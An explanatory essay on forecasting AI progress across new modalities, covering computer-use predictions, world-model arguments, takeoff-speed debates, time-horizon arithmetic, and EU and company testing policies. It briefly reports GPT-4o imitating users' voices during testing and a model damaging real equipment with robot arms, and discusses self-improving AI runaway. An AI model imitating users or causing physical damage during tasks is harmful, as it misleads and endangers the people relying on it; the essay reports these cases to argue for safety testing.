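The second forecast was right to within about a month. Claude Mythos Preview had already scored 85.4% in April, but Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations.

Computer use was one of the AI 2027 scenario's better predictions. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. For instance, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

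Other forecasters were too cautious about computer use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. When the best OSWorld score was 24.5%, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, but the actual result was 72.6%. They were further off on a hacking test that needed no new modality, where they predicted 62% and the best model reached 82%, and they overestimated progress on fixing software bugs. The survey shows no sign that a new modality made progress especially hard to predict. *AI 2027* based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, which worked well for computer use.

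### What LeCun and Li expect from world models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the state that would result from the current state of the world and an imagined action (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). A machine with such a model could compare possible actions before choosing one.

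LeCun's case for learning from more than text includes a calculation, which Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Developers train a large language model on about this much text data, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read.

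The calculation doesn't show that a model needs sight. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data, yet they learn to reason and plan. The number of bytes also overstates what a child learns from vision if, as LeCun argues, most visual detail is useless for prediction. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know it will fall but not in which direction. Trying to predict every pixel is therefore wasteful, so LeCun proposes predicting how a more abstract description of the scene will change. He could reply that blind children learn about the world through touch and movement, but then interaction would matter more than vision.

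Fortune (2026) reports that in January LeCun blamed the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars on AI's inability to deal with the real world. GPT-6 Astra's results with simulated robot arms later that year are some evidence against his view, because this general model improved quickly at physical tasks. But it also damaged real equipment, as one would expect from a system that predicts the consequences of its actions poorly. LeCun would be clearly wrong if general models did unfamiliar chores reliably in ordinary homes without the kind of world model he describes.

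However, he doesn't predict a sudden jump. In the Brown lecture he said that within five years we might, at the very best, be convinced that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence. He also makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks much of the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. Rapid progress in those fields doesn't refute his argument, which gives little reason to expect world models to speed it up.

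Li's position is easier to test because she lists specific failures. In her November 2025 essay, as quoted in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*, she says leading models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and can't navigate mazes or predict basic physics. In July 2026, Li and colleagues discussed why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models. If ordinary general models overcome the failures she lists, the case for a new approach will be weaker. The experiments with models that draw while they reason partly support her position, since drawing helped with only some of the spatial puzzles.

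### Gradual progress or a missing ingredient

The researcher Paul Christiano set out the main case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than today's growth. He argues that many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system with an enormous effect, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with a large effect.

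Christiano's argument implies that a weak version of each new modality will come before a strong one, as happened with computer use, though he doesn't make a separate forecast about modalities. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.5 at controlling robot arms, but it beat the best specialised robot model by only about three points, so its lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence against him. A modality whose first working version far outperformed every existing way of doing the same tasks would be stronger evidence.

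Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects more abrupt changes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements, and *k* is below 1, one initial improvement produces a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) improvements, including itself. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit, so a small change near this threshold can have a huge effect. On this view, a new action modality could cause a jump by letting an AI system run the experiments it needs to improve itself. A long period in which AI did much of AI research without an abrupt acceleration in progress would be evidence against this view.

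In late 2021 and early 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction on which they disagreed, and discussed whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But both had thought gold unlikely, and the result is not evidence about new modalities because the systems worked in ordinary text.

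Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, expects the most abrupt change of the three. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models lack a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. He guesses that once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence may take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. Adding a camera or an arm to a language model wouldn't supply this algorithm, since the cortex seems to use much the same one for sight, hearing and language. Byrnes would be wrong if language models reached superintelligence themselves, or if brain-like systems stayed mediocre for years after they first showed promise.

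Li and LeCun come closest to predicting that a new modality will make general ability possible, but both expect the gains to take years. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect sudden gains, but mainly from better reasoning or learning.

### How to judge a new modality

Suppose a developer gives a general model control of a household robot, and a forecaster wants to know when it will be able to do an eight-hour job half the time. The forecaster needs to know how well the model does now and how fast it is improving:

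time needed = log₂(target horizon ÷ starting horizon) × doubling time

METR's rough figure for making coffee suggests a starting horizon of about two minutes. Eight hours is 240 times as long, or 7.9 doublings. The table shows how many years the model would take to reach eight hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 20 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
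| 2 minutes | 2.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| 4 minutes | 2.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| 8 minutes | 2.0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

The time horizon for computer use has recently doubled about every four months, and the horizon for Tesla's driving software about every 20 months. If the faster modality arrived two years after the slower one, it would still reach an eight-hour horizon first, by more than eight years. A jump in the horizon on arrival also matters less than the growth rate. Quadrupling the starting horizon saves only eight months at the fast rate, and at the slow rate reaching eight hours would still take almost ten years.

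The growth rate is also the hardest number to measure early on. Suppose the model's horizon is two minutes in January and three minutes in July. The doubling time is 6 ÷ log₂(1.5), or about 10 months, so the model would reach the eight-hour target 6.8 years after the January test. But if the July figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.6 minutes, the estimate ranges from 4.7 to 12.3 years. The forecaster should give a wide range and update it after each test.

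The doubling rate can also change. If the horizon doubled every 20 months for three years and every four months after that, the model would reach eight hours in about five years instead of 13. The recent speed-up in simulated robotics is a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

The forecaster should then check whether the modality removes a bottleneck in tasks the model already attempts. Suppose a robot completes 40% of its chores, and half of its failures happen because it can't feel how firmly it is gripping something. A sense of touch could raise its success rate to at most 40% + 0.5 × 60%, or 70%. When o3 got help with clicking, it gained only about half as much as expected from a count of its failures. A similar shortfall here would put the robot at about 55%. That would still be a level jump, and the forecaster could predict it from records of failed attempts before anyone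 installed the sensors.

A new modality should change forecasts of other abilities if training on it improves those abilities too. If training on robot data doesn't improve a model's scores on written problems, forecasters should expect the model to handle a wider range of tasks but leave their forecasts for mathematics and programming unchanged. The experiments with images make this the sensible default. If the scores do improve, forecasters should check whether the same happens with larger models, because a benefit that grows with size could eventually change the rate of general progress.

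### What this means for safety testing

The growth rate should determine how often developers test. If they test every six months and a model's horizon doubles every four months, it can grow 2.8-fold between tests. A developer that wants to take precautions before the horizon reaches one hour would have to act once a test showed 21 minutes. With a doubling time of 20 months, it could wait until a test showed about 49 minutes.

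A new modality can also create risks without any rise in general capability. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o scored only about one point higher than the version of GPT-4 Turbo released a month earlier. But GPT-4o could speak, and OpenAI's system card reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. Tests of written answers would not have found this behavior, which is impossible for a text-only model. OpenAI trained the model to use only approved voices and added a program that stops the conversation if the voice changes.

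Action modalities need even more care because a mistake can have effects outside the conversation. Connecting a model to a bank account may not change its result on a test of whether it knows how to commit fraud, but the possible harm becomes much greater. Developers should therefore repeat the relevant safety tests with the new modality switched on, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### What laws and company policies require

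Under the EU's AI Act, a model's modalities can affect whether it falls under the strictest oversight. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's input and output modalities, the most advanced capabilities for each modality, and the tools the model can use. A model could therefore qualify because it is exceptional at handling biological sequences, even if its general ability is ordinary. But Annex XIII only helps determine which models the stricter rules cover, and doesn't require a new test whenever a developer adds a modality.

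The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance with the Act, comes closer to such a requirement. Its safety chapter (2025) lists processing several modalities, using tools and controlling physical systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories agree to update their risk assessment if a model's capabilities or means of acting change materially, for example through access to additional tools. They also agree to test models with tools like those the models will have in use.

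These commitments don't cover everyone who adds a modality. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the legal duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a finished model to a robot arm may require no further training. Other parts of the EU AI Act may still apply to the finished product, depending on its purpose.

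Company frameworks have mostly tied new tests to computing power or time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Under its first framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A developer could add a modality without meeting any of these conditions.

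OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is broader and covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including "significant new features", if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Screen control or a robot body could easily qualify, but the framework doesn't name new modalities as a trigger, and OpenAI decides which features are significant.
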